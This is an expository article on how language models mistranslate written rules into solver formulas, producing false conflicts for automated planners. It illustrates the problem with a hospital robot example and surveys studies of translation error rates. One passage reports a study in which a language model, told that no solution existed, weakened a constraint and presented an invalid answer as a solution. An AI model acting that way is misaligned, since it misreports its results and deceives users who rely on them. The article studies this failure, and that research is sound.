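# False conflicts between rules caused by language-model translation errors

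## How written rules become constraints on a plan

An automated planner is an artificial intelligence program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It often has to follow rules that people wrote for other people, such as an airline's cancellation policy or a hospital's procedure for handing out drugs. A planner cannot calculate with sentences, so someone must first translate the rules into logical formulas. Designers increasingly use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to do this. They then pass the formulas to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying all of them or proves that no such values exist.

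When the solver proves that no plan satisfies all the formulas, the rules may contradict each other, or the language model may have translated one of them wrongly, in which case the contradiction exists only among the formulas. A planner that treats this false conflict as real may set aside a rule that it could have obeyed.

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do. Formalization is the translation of a written norm into a formula or program that a solver can check. The term refers to both the process of translating and the result.

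### From a sentence to a formula

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, formalized the policy of an airline's customer-service agent, a language model that looks up, cancels and refunds bookings by calling software tools. One of the rules is "Check flown status before cancelling." Slightly simplified, its formula is:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. (c′ before c) ∧ (c′ and c concern the same reservation) ∧ (c′ returned "true")

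The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is at least one", and ∧ means "and". So for every call that cancels a reservation, there must be at least one earlier call that looked for flown flights on the same reservation and found none. The five-word written rule doesn't state that the check must be on the same reservation or what its result must be. The translator had to add both conditions, as any reader would. Even a good formalization therefore contains more than the original sentence, and a bad one can add the wrong conditions.

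Once the rule is a formula, a program can test a plan against it. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools, because the plan skips the check for flown flights. Across 207 tasks, their agents never broke a specification. This result measures conformance to the formulas, so its value depends on the formulas being right. A language model drafted them, and the researchers then went through the policy by hand, clause by clause.

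Rejecting one plan is routine, since the planner can try another. Planners that search for a plan directly from the formulas can reach a stronger conclusion, that no plan exists. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes one such robot system, LIMP, and notes that its claim to correctness is relative to the translated specification, to its grounding (which real objects the names in the formulas stand for) and to the actions in the robot's model of the world. Likewise, when such a planner finds no plan, the result must mean only that none exists given these formulas and this description of the world.

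### Must, must not, may

Deontic logic studies obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that one basic notion is enough to define the others. If that notion is "obligatory", an action is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory, and permitted when not doing it is not obligatory. These notions closely parallel the quantifiers. In the standard theory, something is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none.

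In planning, an "acceptable world" can be read as a plan that obeys all the norms. An action is then obligatory if every compliant plan contains it, and forbidden if no compliant plan does. If the norms conflict so that there are no compliant plans, both conditions are trivially true of any action, so every action is both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic avoids this by assuming that at least one acceptable world always exists. Planning can't rely on this assumption, because the solver is run to find out whether a compliant plan exists.

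### What a solver returns

Microsoft Research's *Z3 API in Python*, a tutorial for the solver Z3, has examples small enough to check by hand. In one, the constraints on two whole numbers x and y are that x is greater than 2, y is less than 10, and x + 2y equals 7. The values x = 7 and y = 0 satisfy all three, so the set is satisfiable, and logicians call this pair of values a model of the set. No number is both greater than 4 and less than 0, so for those constraints the solver returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable. It can also return "unknown", as it does in the tutorial when given the constraint that 2 to the power x equals 3. An x exists, but Z3 can't handle the problem, so a planner should never treat "unknown" as proof that no plan exists.

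When the formulas are norms and the unknowns are the steps and timings of a plan, the formalized norms are called infeasible if no available plan satisfies them all in the given situation. The same set of norms can be feasible in the morning and infeasible in the afternoon, after a robot has broken down.

### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose that a hospital has one robot, which carries drugs from the pharmacy to the wards under four norms.

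| | Written norm | Formalization, in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | A controlled drug needs a second signature before it leaves the pharmacy, except in an emergency. | For every order: if the drug is controlled and the order is not an emergency, at least one second signatory has signed by the time it leaves. |
| R2 | An emergency order must reach the ward within five minutes. | For every order: if it is an emergency, its arrival time is at most 5. |
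| R3 | A pharmacist must approve every order before it leaves. | For every order: at least one pharmacist has approved it by the time it leaves. |
| R4 | A delivery to the isolation ward waits for an escort. | For every order: if it goes to the isolation ward, an escort is there by the time it leaves. |

The order comes in at minute 0. The solver also needs travel times and staff availability. Every ward is four minutes from the pharmacy, and the second signatory and the escort are each ten minutes away. One pharmacist is off duty for an hour, but a colleague at the counter can approve an order at once.

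An emergency order for morphine, a controlled drug, comes in from the surgical ward. R1 does not require a second signature, because the order is an emergency. R4 does not apply, because the surgical ward is not the isolation ward. R3 requires approval from one pharmacist, and the pharmacist at the counter gives it at minute 0. The trip takes four minutes and R2 requires arrival by minute 5, so the robot must leave by minute 1. It leaves at minute 0 and arrives at minute 4. The formulas are satisfiable, and the plan complies with all four norms.

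R1's exception permits the robot to leave without the second signature but does not require it to. A plan cannot violate a permission, so permissions mostly enter a formalization as exceptions to other norms. In this case, though, waiting for the signatory would delay departure until minute 10, which is too late to satisfy R2 given the distance, so every compliant plan has the robot leave without the second signature.

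If two emergency orders come in at the same time for wards in opposite directions, no plan can satisfy R2, which requires both deliveries by minute 5. The robot reaches the first ward at minute 4, then needs four minutes to return to the pharmacy and four more to reach the other ward, so the second delivery happens at minute 12 at the earliest. Loading both drugs at the start doesn't help, because the robot still has to go back past the pharmacy to reach the other ward.

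Two applications of a single norm clash here, but they do not logically contradict each other. With a second robot, both orders would be delivered at minute 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conflicts are often contingent in this way, with two obligations that circumstances make impossible to fulfill together. Most of the logics that philosophers have built to tolerate conflicts concentrate on the textbook case, in which there is an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it. A planner has to be ready for both kinds, but comparing the rules will not reveal the contingent kind, because it depends on the facts of the situation.

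### Three causes of one verdict

An infeasible verdict can have three causes, which can be distinguished precisely by comparing sets of plans. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), which studies solver programs written by language models, compares the solutions allowed by the model's formalization with those allowed by a trusted reference. A formalization that is too strict allows only some of the true solutions, and if it allows none, the recorded verdict is "no solution".

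Norms require one more set because the people who wrote the text can make mistakes too. For a given situation, let F be the set of plans that the formalization allows, T the set that the written text allows, and I the set that the norms would allow if they were written as their authors intend. An infeasible verdict means that F is empty, and the right response depends on T and I.

If T is not empty, the result is a *spurious conflict*, meaning an infeasibility that disappears when the norms are translated correctly. Suppose the language model drops the exception from R1. The formula then requires a second signature for the emergency morphine, which the written rules do not. The signatory needs ten minutes to get there, so the robot arrives at minute 14 at the earliest, which violates R2. The model could also cause a spurious conflict by widening a norm's scope or choosing the wrong quantifier.

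If T is empty but I is not, the result is a *drafting fault*, which is a clash in the written text that its authors did not intend. A correct translation reproduces the clash. Suppose the hospital meant to exempt emergencies but issued R1 without the words "except in an emergency". A correct translation then also requires the second signature, and the morphine is again late.

If T and I are both empty, the result is a *genuine conflict*, one that remains when the norms are both correctly translated and written as their authors intend. The two simultaneous emergencies are the example. The authors want every emergency order on its ward within five minutes, R2 says so, and the formula matches. (Philosophers can fairly doubt that authors always have an intention definite enough to settle such a case.)

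The solver receives the same formulas whether the model dropped an exception from one hospital's rulebook or the other hospital's rulebook never had one, so even a better solver couldn't tell the two cases apart. With the two emergencies, the formulas differ but the output is still "unsat". Sarkar (2026) points out in *From Errors to Proofs* that nobody can tell from the verdict alone whether a translation added a constraint the text never stated or faithfully translated a problem that has no solution.

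A conflict can be real even when the translation is wrong. If the model drops R1's exception on the day of the two emergencies, the formalization needs fixing, but the conflict remains after the fix because there is still only one robot. A conflict is spurious if the infeasibility goes away under a correct translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives a natural standard for correctness, which is that the text and the formal policy must agree on what to authorize in every state the system can reach. The paper adds that nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous at every level.

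The definitions also take the facts as given. If someone had mistakenly entered the trip to the surgical ward as six minutes, the morphine order would be infeasible even with every norm translated perfectly. A planner should rule out such factual errors before attributing the infeasibility to a norm.

Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to compile written policies into rules that block an agent's tool calls. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could proceed. This is best classed as a spurious conflict, since no competent reader takes the clause to forbid authentication. A very literal reader could blame the words "any action" and call it a drafting fault, so the classification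 depends on what one counts as the meaning of a text. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) cites a clearer drafting fault in legislation. In a 1995 case, the Utah Supreme Court found a provision "entirely inoperable" because its commands were irreconcilable, so even a flawless translation of it would have been unsatisfiable.

### Repair, a question, or relaxation

A spurious conflict calls for *repair*, which means changing the formalization to match the written norm. The planner gives up nothing by doing this. Chaudhri and colleagues treat the natural-language regulation as the authoritative source of legal meaning and any computational version as a supporting artifact. On that view, the planner has no obligation to follow a formula that departs from its text.

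When the fault is in the drafting of a rule, the translation needs no repair because the formula already matches the text. The planner may have a good guess at what the rule's authors meant, but acting on it would mean rewriting the hospital's rules. The planner should ask the authors instead. If they amend the text, it can translate the new version.

In a genuine conflict, the planner, or a person with the authority to decide, must choose between norms or between two applications of the same norm. They do this by *relaxation*, which means deliberately giving up or weakening a norm so that some plan becomes possible. In the hospital, they must decide which of the two orders to let arrive at minute 12. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), for example, offers a calculus for resolving conflicts between norms that guide an agent's plans,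 but such methods are useful only once it is clear that a choice is necessary.

The same edit can be a repair or a relaxation. Adding "unless the order is an emergency" to R1's formula is a repair if the rulebook contains that exception, and a relaxation if it does not. The solver returns the same plan in both cases, with the morphine on the ward at minute 4. If the rulebook does not contain the exception, that plan breaks the rules, because the robot carries a controlled drug out of the pharmacy without a required signature.

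A system that treats every infeasible verdict alike will therefore mishandle either translation errors or real conflicts. Xie (2026), in *ORPilot*, describes a tool that turns business problems into optimization models and sends each infeasible result back to the language model for another attempt. This works when the model has made a mistake, but when the user's requirements contradict each other, no retry can succeed, so the tool uses up its attempts and reports a failure. Xie proposes a classifier to separate "formulation infeasibility" from "problem infeasibility", so that in the second case the tool tells the user and stops. This is an improvement, but it is too coarse for norms, because "problem infeasibility" covers both badly written rules and rules that were meant as written.

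A model told that a problem has no solution may waste retries or, worse, weaken the rules until the solver returns one. Sarkar gave two language models 14 problems that had no solution, among other tasks, and in one setting told them only that the solver had found nothing. The weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, presented a "solution" to 11 of the 14. One of these impossible problems was to color four points, all neighbors of one another, with three colors so that no two neighbors match. The model's first formalization was correct, but when told that there was no answer, the model weakened the rule about neighbors until the solver returned a coloring with two neighboring points in the same color.

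## How a translation error creates a conflict

When the language model correctly translates all four hospital norms into formulas, the robot leaves with the emergency morphine at minute 0 and arrives at minute 4. A wrong condition or symbol in one formula can leave the robot with no plan that satisfies all four.

In the formulas below, o is an order, → means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not". The terms leave(o) and arrive(o) are the minutes at which the order leaves the pharmacy and reaches its ward, so arrive(o) = leave(o) + 4. A signature, approval or escort counts only if it is there by the time the order leaves. R2, the five-minute rule for emergencies, is:

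∀o. emergency(o) → arrive(o) ≤ 5

### Three errors in one delivery

A norm's scope is the set of agents, actions, objects and situations to which it applies. R4 covers only deliveries to the isolation ward, but a model can easily apply it to every ward:

Correct: ∀o. isolation(o) → escorted(o)

Wrong: ∀o. escorted(o)

The escort is ten minutes away, so the morphine for the surgical ward arrives at minute 14 at the earliest and R2 fails. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested how faithfully two language models translate English premises into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They call this error a "dropped antecedent", meaning that the translation omits the "if" part of an implication. Yu and colleagues found a similar case in an airline's policy. A model attached a confirmation requirement to eight tools that only look things up or calculate,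 so the agent would have needed the user's approval just to check a flight's status.

An exception is a condition under which a norm that would otherwise apply does not. With s for a second signatory, R1 with and without its exception is:

Correct: ∀o. (controlled(o) ∧ ¬emergency(o)) → ∃s. signed(s, o)

Wrong: ∀o. controlled(o) → ∃s. signed(s, o)

The signatory is also ten minutes away, so the morphine again arrives at minute 14. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, call this "silent scope omission", because the output looks compliant and fails only in the edge cases the exception was meant to cover. The logical error is the same as in R4, a missing condition in the "if" part, but exceptions are easier to lose because drafters often put them at the end of a clause or in another section. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns policy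 documents into rules, and reports that scope errors recur when the key words are far from the clause or behind a cross-reference.

The third error is a wrong quantifier. With p for a pharmacist, R3 is:

Correct: ∀o. ∃p. approved(p, o)

Wrong: ∀o. ∀p. approved(p, o)

The wrong formula requires approval from every pharmacist, including the one who is off duty for an hour, so the morphine leaves at minute 60 and arrives at minute 64.

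This mistake is easy to make in English because "a" can mean either "every" or "at least one". In R1, "a controlled drug" means every controlled drug, while in R3 "a pharmacist" means at least one pharmacist. Kim and colleagues found that the sentence "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated with "there is" in one run and "for every" in another. R3 also has a third reading, ∃p. ∀o. approved(p, o), which would impractically require the same pharmacist to approve every order.

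*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) has a language model check quantifiers against its knowledge of the world, which should catch a formula meaning "all animals are mammals". I expect this to help less with norms. A hospital could require every pharmacist's approval, so a formula that mistakenly requires it would contradict the rulebook without contradicting any fact about the world.

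None of the three wrong formulas logically contradicts R2. If the escort were already standing at the counter, the wrong R4 would cause no delay. Without an emergency, the wrong formulas would only delay some deliveries, and the solver would still return a plan. The error can therefore go unnoticed for months, until an emergency order brings the wrong formula into conflict with R2, which the model translated correctly.

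### Stronger and weaker formulas

In this situation, all three wrong formulas are stronger than the correct ones, meaning that every plan that satisfies a wrong formula also satisfies its correct version. A short proof shows that an error can create a conflict only if it rules out a plan that the correct formula allows.

Fix the situation, and let φ₁, ..., φₙ be the correct formulas. Write S(φ) for the set of available plans that satisfy φ. The plans that the written text allows are

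T = S(φ₁) ∩ S(φ₂) ∩ ... ∩ S(φₙ),

where ∩ keeps only the plans that belong to all the sets. Now suppose that the model writes ψ in place of φ₁. The plans that the formalization allows are

F = S(ψ) ∩ S(φ₂) ∩ ... ∩ S(φₙ).

If ψ is stronger than φ₁, then S(ψ) is a subset of S(φ₁), so F is a subset of T. F can therefore be empty even when T is not, as in the three hospital errors. If ψ is weaker, S(φ₁) is a subset of S(ψ), so T is a subset of F, and a feasible set of norms stays feasible. The same holds if the model weakens several formulas at once. Every spurious conflict therefore involves at least one formula that excludes a plan its written norm allows. To find the cause, one can look for demands that are in the formulas but not in the text.

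Weakening has its own danger. If T is empty, F may still contain a plan, and the solver returns it although the norms really conflict. Take the two simultaneous emergencies, and suppose that the model writes R2 as

∃o. emergency(o) ∧ arrive(o) ≤ 5.

This formula requires only one emergency order to arrive on time. The solver returns a plan that delivers one order at minute 4 and the other at minute 12, and nobody learns that the robot is about to break R2. On a day with no emergencies, no plan can satisfy the formula because it requires an emergency order to exist, so the solver reports a conflict where there is none. Whether a wrong formula is stronger or weaker than the correct one can therefore depend on that day's circumstances.

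Whether a translation error creates a conflict can also depend on how the system encodes its rules. Some of the rules that Yu and colleagues' language model extracted check an argument that the tool doesn't take. The condition in such a rule can never hold, so a rule that blocks a call *until* the condition holds blocks it forever, while a rule that blocks a call *while* the condition holds never blocks anything. On a suite of simulated Slack tasks, they repaired a rule of the second kind by giving it a broader condition. Attacks had succeeded in 15 of 105 trials before the change and succeeded in none after it, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The new condition was stricter than the policy required, so it blocked legitimate plans as well as harmful ones.

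Omissions can also either create a conflict or hide one. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (2025), Horner, Mateis and colleagues had language models formalize an Australian consumer code for telecommunications. One provision lets a supplier close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. One example formalization permits closure in each of these cases but omits the general prohibition on closing complaints. Because it forbids nothing, it could never cause a conflict. The paper also mentions models that join conditions with "and" where the law has "or". In this provision, that error would make closing a complaint much harder than the law does.

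When exceptions are nested, omitting one strengthens or weakens the norm, alternating with each level. If R1 ended "except in an emergency, unless the patient is a child", dropping the whole exception would strengthen the norm, because every controlled drug would then need a second signature. Dropping only "unless the patient is a child" would weaken it, because emergency orders for children could then go out without a second signature. Chen and colleagues found that language models do much worse on nested exceptions than on simple rules, even when the texts are equally long. Some of those errors will create false conflicts, and the rest will hide real ones.

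### Permissions that the system must honor

Widening a permission that serves as an exception, like the one in R1, weakens the formula, so by the proof above it can't create a conflict. It can create one if the system has to guarantee that whatever the rules permit is possible.

Suppose that the pharmacy has an automatic door, and that allowed(o) means that the door lets order o out without a second signature. R1 now gives the door two instructions:

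∀o. emergency(o) → allowed(o)

∀o. (controlled(o) ∧ ¬emergency(o)) → ¬allowed(o)

If the model widens the permission to ∀o. allowed(o), the door must both let a routine morphine order out unsigned and keep it in, which is impossible. This is consistent with the proof, because the wider permission is the stronger formula. It constrains the door for every order, while the correct permission constrains it only for emergency orders.

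A model can also turn a permission into an obligation. *PolicyKG* (2026), which translates institutional policies with a small model, Mistral 7B, reports this error for 22 of 75 permissions and attributes it to the ambiguity of "may", which can express either permission or possibility. One of Horner and colleagues' early prompts also produced a rule in which the customer's consent *obliged* the supplier to close the complaint, but later versions of the prompt did not. In the hospital example, a fifth norm could say that the robot may wait at the pharmacy to combine orders. If the model writes "must wait" and the next order comes in at minute 8, the morphine misses its deadline.

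### Invented, reversed and misplaced conditions

Some wrong formulas have no counterpart in the text. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that language models added axioms with no basis in the source, such as obligations that survive a contract's end. In the hospital example, a model might add that a nurse must confirm each order by phone. If the call takes three minutes, the morphine arrives at minute 7. This sort of error can be hard to spot because correct formulas also contain unwritten conditions that a competent reader would supply, as with the airline rule about flown flights.

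Reversed polarity means that the formula blocks what the norm permits, or the other way round. Yu and colleagues give an example from a telephone company's policy. The clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time when an agent should send one. In R1, losing the symbol ¬ is enough:

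∀o. (controlled(o) ∧ emergency(o)) → ∃s. signed(s, o)

The mistranslated formula is neither stronger nor weaker than the correct one. It makes emergency morphine wait for a signature and miss its deadline, and it lets routine morphine leave without one. Yu and colleagues saw models invert whole rules. They stopped this by having the model fill in only the condition in "block when ...", from which a program works out the type of rule, but the model can still choose the wrong condition.

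A model can also keep an exception but attach it to the wrong clause. Chen and colleagues found that models are good at locating the relevant passages and much worse at attaching them to the right parent. Suppose a model attaches "except in an emergency" to R3 instead of R1. Without the exception in R1, the morphine must wait for the second signature, and the solver finds no plan. The exception in R3 also means that emergency orders no longer need a pharmacist's approval, but only the change to R1 shows up as a conflict. If someone restores R1's exception without removing R3's, the formulas become feasible, but the robot is allowed to carry drugs no pharmacist has approved.

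Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents an error that is simpler and more drastic. Its Automated Reasoning checks use language models to turn a document, such as a staff handbook, into logical rules, and then use a solver to check a chatbot's answers against them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this as a well-formed rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

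The symbol `=>` is an implication, so a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave. If the extraction keeps only the conclusion, the rule becomes a bare assertion:

`(= eligibleForParentalLeave true)`

The solver now treats eligibility as a permanent fact. Any input that mentions someone who is not eligible contradicts that fact, and the system returns the result IMPOSSIBLE. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckImpossibleFinding* says this result means that no valid claim can be made because of logical contradictions in the premises or the rules. A user who claims to work both full-time and part-time therefore gets the same result even when the rules are correct. Bare assertions are appropriate for limits such as "an account balance is never negative". AWS regards other uses of them as the most common and most damaging mistake in its users' policies.

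A wrong connective can do the same to a norm's "if" part. If the model writes R4 with "and" instead of "if ... then", the formula is

∀o. isolation(o) ∧ escorted(o),

which asserts that every order goes to the isolation ward. An order for the surgical ward contradicts this at once, with no deadline involved. At least the hospital would notice on the first day, whereas a missing exception can wait for an emergency. In a theorem prover the symptom would be the reverse, as anything at all follows from contradictory axioms. Kim and colleagues therefore had to watch for contradictions that let a model "prove" its answer.

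### Wrong background facts

Correctly translated rules can still produce a false conflict if the facts supplied with them are wrong. AWS warns against assigning each customer exactly one type from a list, such as "veteran" or "teacher". If a customer is both, the description of that customer contradicts itself before any rule applies. AWS recommends using two separate yes-or-no variables instead.

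A study of classroom privacy relies on the same assumption on a larger scale. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) asked 451 people 1,411 questions about who may share a student's information with whom, with about 30 people answering each question. One question was whether a professor may share a student's grades with a teaching assistant (TA) on condition of confidentiality. A norm counted as approved if more than half of those asked said yes, which gave 315 approved and 1,096 disapproved norms. A program that used no language model turned the approved norms into logical rules. For each disapproved norm, the solver Z3 then checked whether the approved norms prevented that flow of information.

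When the researchers assumed that nobody holds two roles, they found no clashes. They then used a more realistic description, in which some TAs are also students and every department chair is also a professor. Under this description, the approved norms failed to prevent 138 of the 1,096 disapproved flows. For example, respondents had approved of a professor sharing a test result with a TA but disapproved of sharing it with other students. If the TA is also a student, the same act is both permitted and prohibited.

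The false assumption that nobody holds two roles can create a contradiction or hide a conflict. In Amazon's example, the solver starts from a real customer who is both a veteran and a teacher, so the assumption contradicts a true description. In the classroom study, Z3 searched through possible people for someone whose roles bring two norms into conflict, and the assumption excluded exactly those people. A designer who checks a rulebook in advance may therefore find no conflicts only because a background fact is wrong, and they will appear later, when the planner runs.

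The 138 clashes were already in the norms before the facts were corrected. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues think the clashes point to assumptions that respondents left unstated. Elsewhere in the paper, they write a similar prohibition with an exception, "unless that other student is a TA", which would resolve the example. If respondents meant to include that exception, the clash comes from a drafting error, and no change to the translation alone would be faithful to what they approved.

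### Why exceptions are fragile

In classical logic, adding a formula to a set can only rule out plans. It can't cancel a requirement imposed by another formula, as an exception does in ordinary language. A translator who works through a text sentence by sentence therefore can't add an exception as a separate formula, and has to go back and add a condition to the general rule. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* likewise tells users that all the rules apply at once and that none takes priority over another.

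AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* has a worked example. Rule A makes full-time employees eligible for leave. Rule B makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. Most people would read B as an exception to A, but as plain implications they contradict each other for a full-time employee with three months' service, and the result is IMPOSSIBLE. AWS suggests merging them into one rule:

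`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 6)) eligibleForLeave)`

The merged rule removes the contradiction, but it has no consequence for an employee with three months' service, so the system would no longer reject the claim that this person is eligible. It is safer to add the condition to Rule A and keep Rule B. Chen and colleagues' format for translated rules enforces this pairing. If T is the condition that triggers an exception, the general rule must contain "not T" and the exception must contain T, each linked to the words it came from.

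*Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that another kind of logic, defeasible logic, was designed for this pattern of exceptions to exceptions. Its rules, written with ⇒, hold only if no opposing rule defeats them, and a superiority relation, written >, records which rule beats which. In an example from *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, birds typically fly, but birds with broken wings typically don't. Unless one of these rules has priority, we can't conclude whether a bird with a broken wing can fly. Giving the second rule priority lets us conclude that it can't.

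Defeasible deontic logic, which Horner and colleagues used, adds [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition and [P] for permission. R1 becomes a general rule g, an exception e and a priority:

g: controlled(o) ⇒ [O] signed(o)

e: controlled(o), emergency(o) ⇒ [P] ¬signed(o)

e > g

The translator can now add the exception without changing g, but it can also omit the last line. Then both rules apply to the emergency morphine, and the logic proves neither the obligation to get a signature nor the permission to go without one. If the planner enforces only proven obligations, the robot leaves at once, which is correct in this case. If the planner requires a proven permission to skip a signature, the robot waits and the morphine is late, just as if the exception were missing. When two obligations conflict and no priority is set between them, the first kind of planner enforces neither. A solver using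 plain implications would have returned "unsat", which might have led someone to investigate.

Some systems work out priorities from the rules themselves. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), one obligation overrides another if the two are incompatible given the hard facts and the condition of the first is strictly more specific. By that test, e would override g, because every controlled emergency order is a controlled order but not vice versa. The test doesn't help with Amazon's leave rules, since neither "full-time" nor "six months or less" is more specific than the other. If the model drops e altogether, the signature rule conflicts with the five-minute deadline, and the test gives neither rule priority because neither "emergency" nor "controlled" is a special case of the other.

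In those cases someone has to supply the priority. Antoniou and colleagues prove that every defeasible theory has an equivalent one without priorities, so a translator can instead write the same information into the rules' conditions. Either way, the information has to come from the text, and a model may not extract it unless asked. In their best prompt, Horner and colleagues ask for the rules and their deontic operators, but not for the priorities between the rules.

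## How often translations go wrong in this way

Researchers have mostly counted wrong translations, and only those that make a norm too strict can cause a false conflict.

Language models often make errors when they translate text into formal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that they write formulas with valid syntax more than 90% of the time in linear temporal logic, a logic for the order of events. They get the meaning wrong much more often than the syntax. For open-ended tasks, no study in the survey reported a rate of wrong meanings below 10%. *FOL-Proof* (2026) compared 3,000 language-model translations with reference formulas, in a test that was not specific to norms. A solver would have rejected 1,288 as malformed and accepted the other 1,712, but only 692 of the accepted formulas matched the reference.

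### Rules that could never work

Yu and colleagues counted defects in rules meant to control an agent. They took the policies of an airline and an online retailer from τ²-bench, a public test for customer-service agents, and had gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, translate each policy five times. This produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer, many of them duplicates. A program then compared each candidate with the list of tools the agent can call and found defects in 29 of the airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the retailer candidates (13%). All the defective candidates named real tools but would have run incorrectly.

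| Defect | Airline | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule covers every tool, and the program can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| The condition depends on information that the tool doesn't take as input | 8 | 1 |
| The rule requires the user's approval for tools that only look things up or calculate | 5 | 0 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
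| Total | 29 | 7 |

The four self-blocking candidates are versions of the authentication rule described earlier, which also blocked the two lookup tools that do the authenticating. The retailer's policy says "At the beginning of the conversation, you have to authenticate the user identity", and adds that the agent should do this by finding the user's ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. Each method has its own lookup tool. As a formula, the model's rule is:

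∀t : Tool. call(t) → (the user is authenticated before t runs)

The rule forbids the first tool call in any plan, because no earlier call has authenticated the user. A plan that obeys the rule therefore can't contain any calls. If a customer wanted to return a parcel, a solver would correctly report that no plan satisfies the formula.

The correct formula has a narrower scope:

∀t : Tool. (call(t) ∧ t is not one of the two lookup tools) → (the user is authenticated before t runs)

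The program made this repair automatically, using a table of which tools can satisfy each condition. The repaired rule still covers ten other tools, including the ones that cancel orders and change addresses.

A stronger model made fewer of these mistakes but also made one of the worst. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model compile the airline's policy, six of its 91 candidate rules depended on information that the tool doesn't take. One of the 15 resulting rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run. None of those tools can authenticate a user, so the rule would have blocked every call. A final check removed it when the system loaded it.

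The figures for the smaller model are percentages of candidates, so a mistake repeated in several runs counts several times. To see what would reach an agent, Yu and colleagues drew a fresh set of candidates and switched off all the checks. In the resulting set, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

These counts also leave out some errors. The program checks one rule at a time, so it passes two rules that each block the tool the other one needs. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and their system loaded it without flagging a problem. The program also can't detect a rule that runs smoothly but has the wrong meaning. For example, the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on using the tool that changes flights, but agents also use that tool to change only the cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy. The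 rule passed every check and went into use. In a sample of 15 calls from recorded conversations that the rule would have blocked, all were attempts to change only the cabin. A planner trying to arrange such an upgrade would face a false conflict.

### Exceptions that go missing

Dropping an exception usually makes a norm stricter. Chen and colleagues measured how often models drop exceptions, using a test of 2,290 items called NormBench. The items are 1,524 Chinese provisions, official English translations of 500 of them, and 266 English provisions from US tax law, the European Union's data protection regulation and company policies. A model has to turn each provision into a tree that shows which clause limits which, and link every part of the tree to words in the text. Legally trained annotators checked the reference trees.

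The test included three closed frontier models. In passages that contain an exception, Gemini 3 Pro missed 45% of the words that trigger it, GPT-5.2 missed 43% and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 36%.

For attaching conditions and exceptions to the right clause, Chen and colleagues give each model a score called F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the correct links a model finds with how many of its own links are correct. They broke the scores down by depth for two of these models and for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open one:

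| Model | No exception | One exception | Nested exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The scores are low even for rules without exceptions, partly because a model can lose credit for a link by marking slightly different words. The drop in scores as rules gain exceptions is therefore more informative than the scores themselves. GPT-5.2's score falls by about two thirds between rules without exceptions and rules with nested ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's falls by almost half. The task is also hard for people. The annotators' trees matched only 71% of the time before they discussed their differences.

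To build their test, Chen and colleagues had a strong language model draft the reference trees, which annotators then corrected. The annotators found that only 80 of 200 sampled drafts needed no structural changes. Where exceptions were nested, only a quarter needed none.

NormBench splits its provisions into shorter passages, and about 9% of these contain an explicit exception. If a model misses 36% to 45% of the exceptions, it loses an exception in roughly 3% to 4% of all passages. The rate could be lower for an ordinary rulebook, because Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for provisions with exceptions. It could also be lower for current models, because GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones.

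### Too strict or too permissive

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, tested how well a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote policies in Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They also recorded the direction of some of its errors. For each of 200 cases, a program compiled a structured specification into a reference policy, and a language model rewrote the specification as ordinary prose. GPT-6-Luna received only the prose and a list of the terms it could use. Its policy counted as correct only if a solver proved that it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference.

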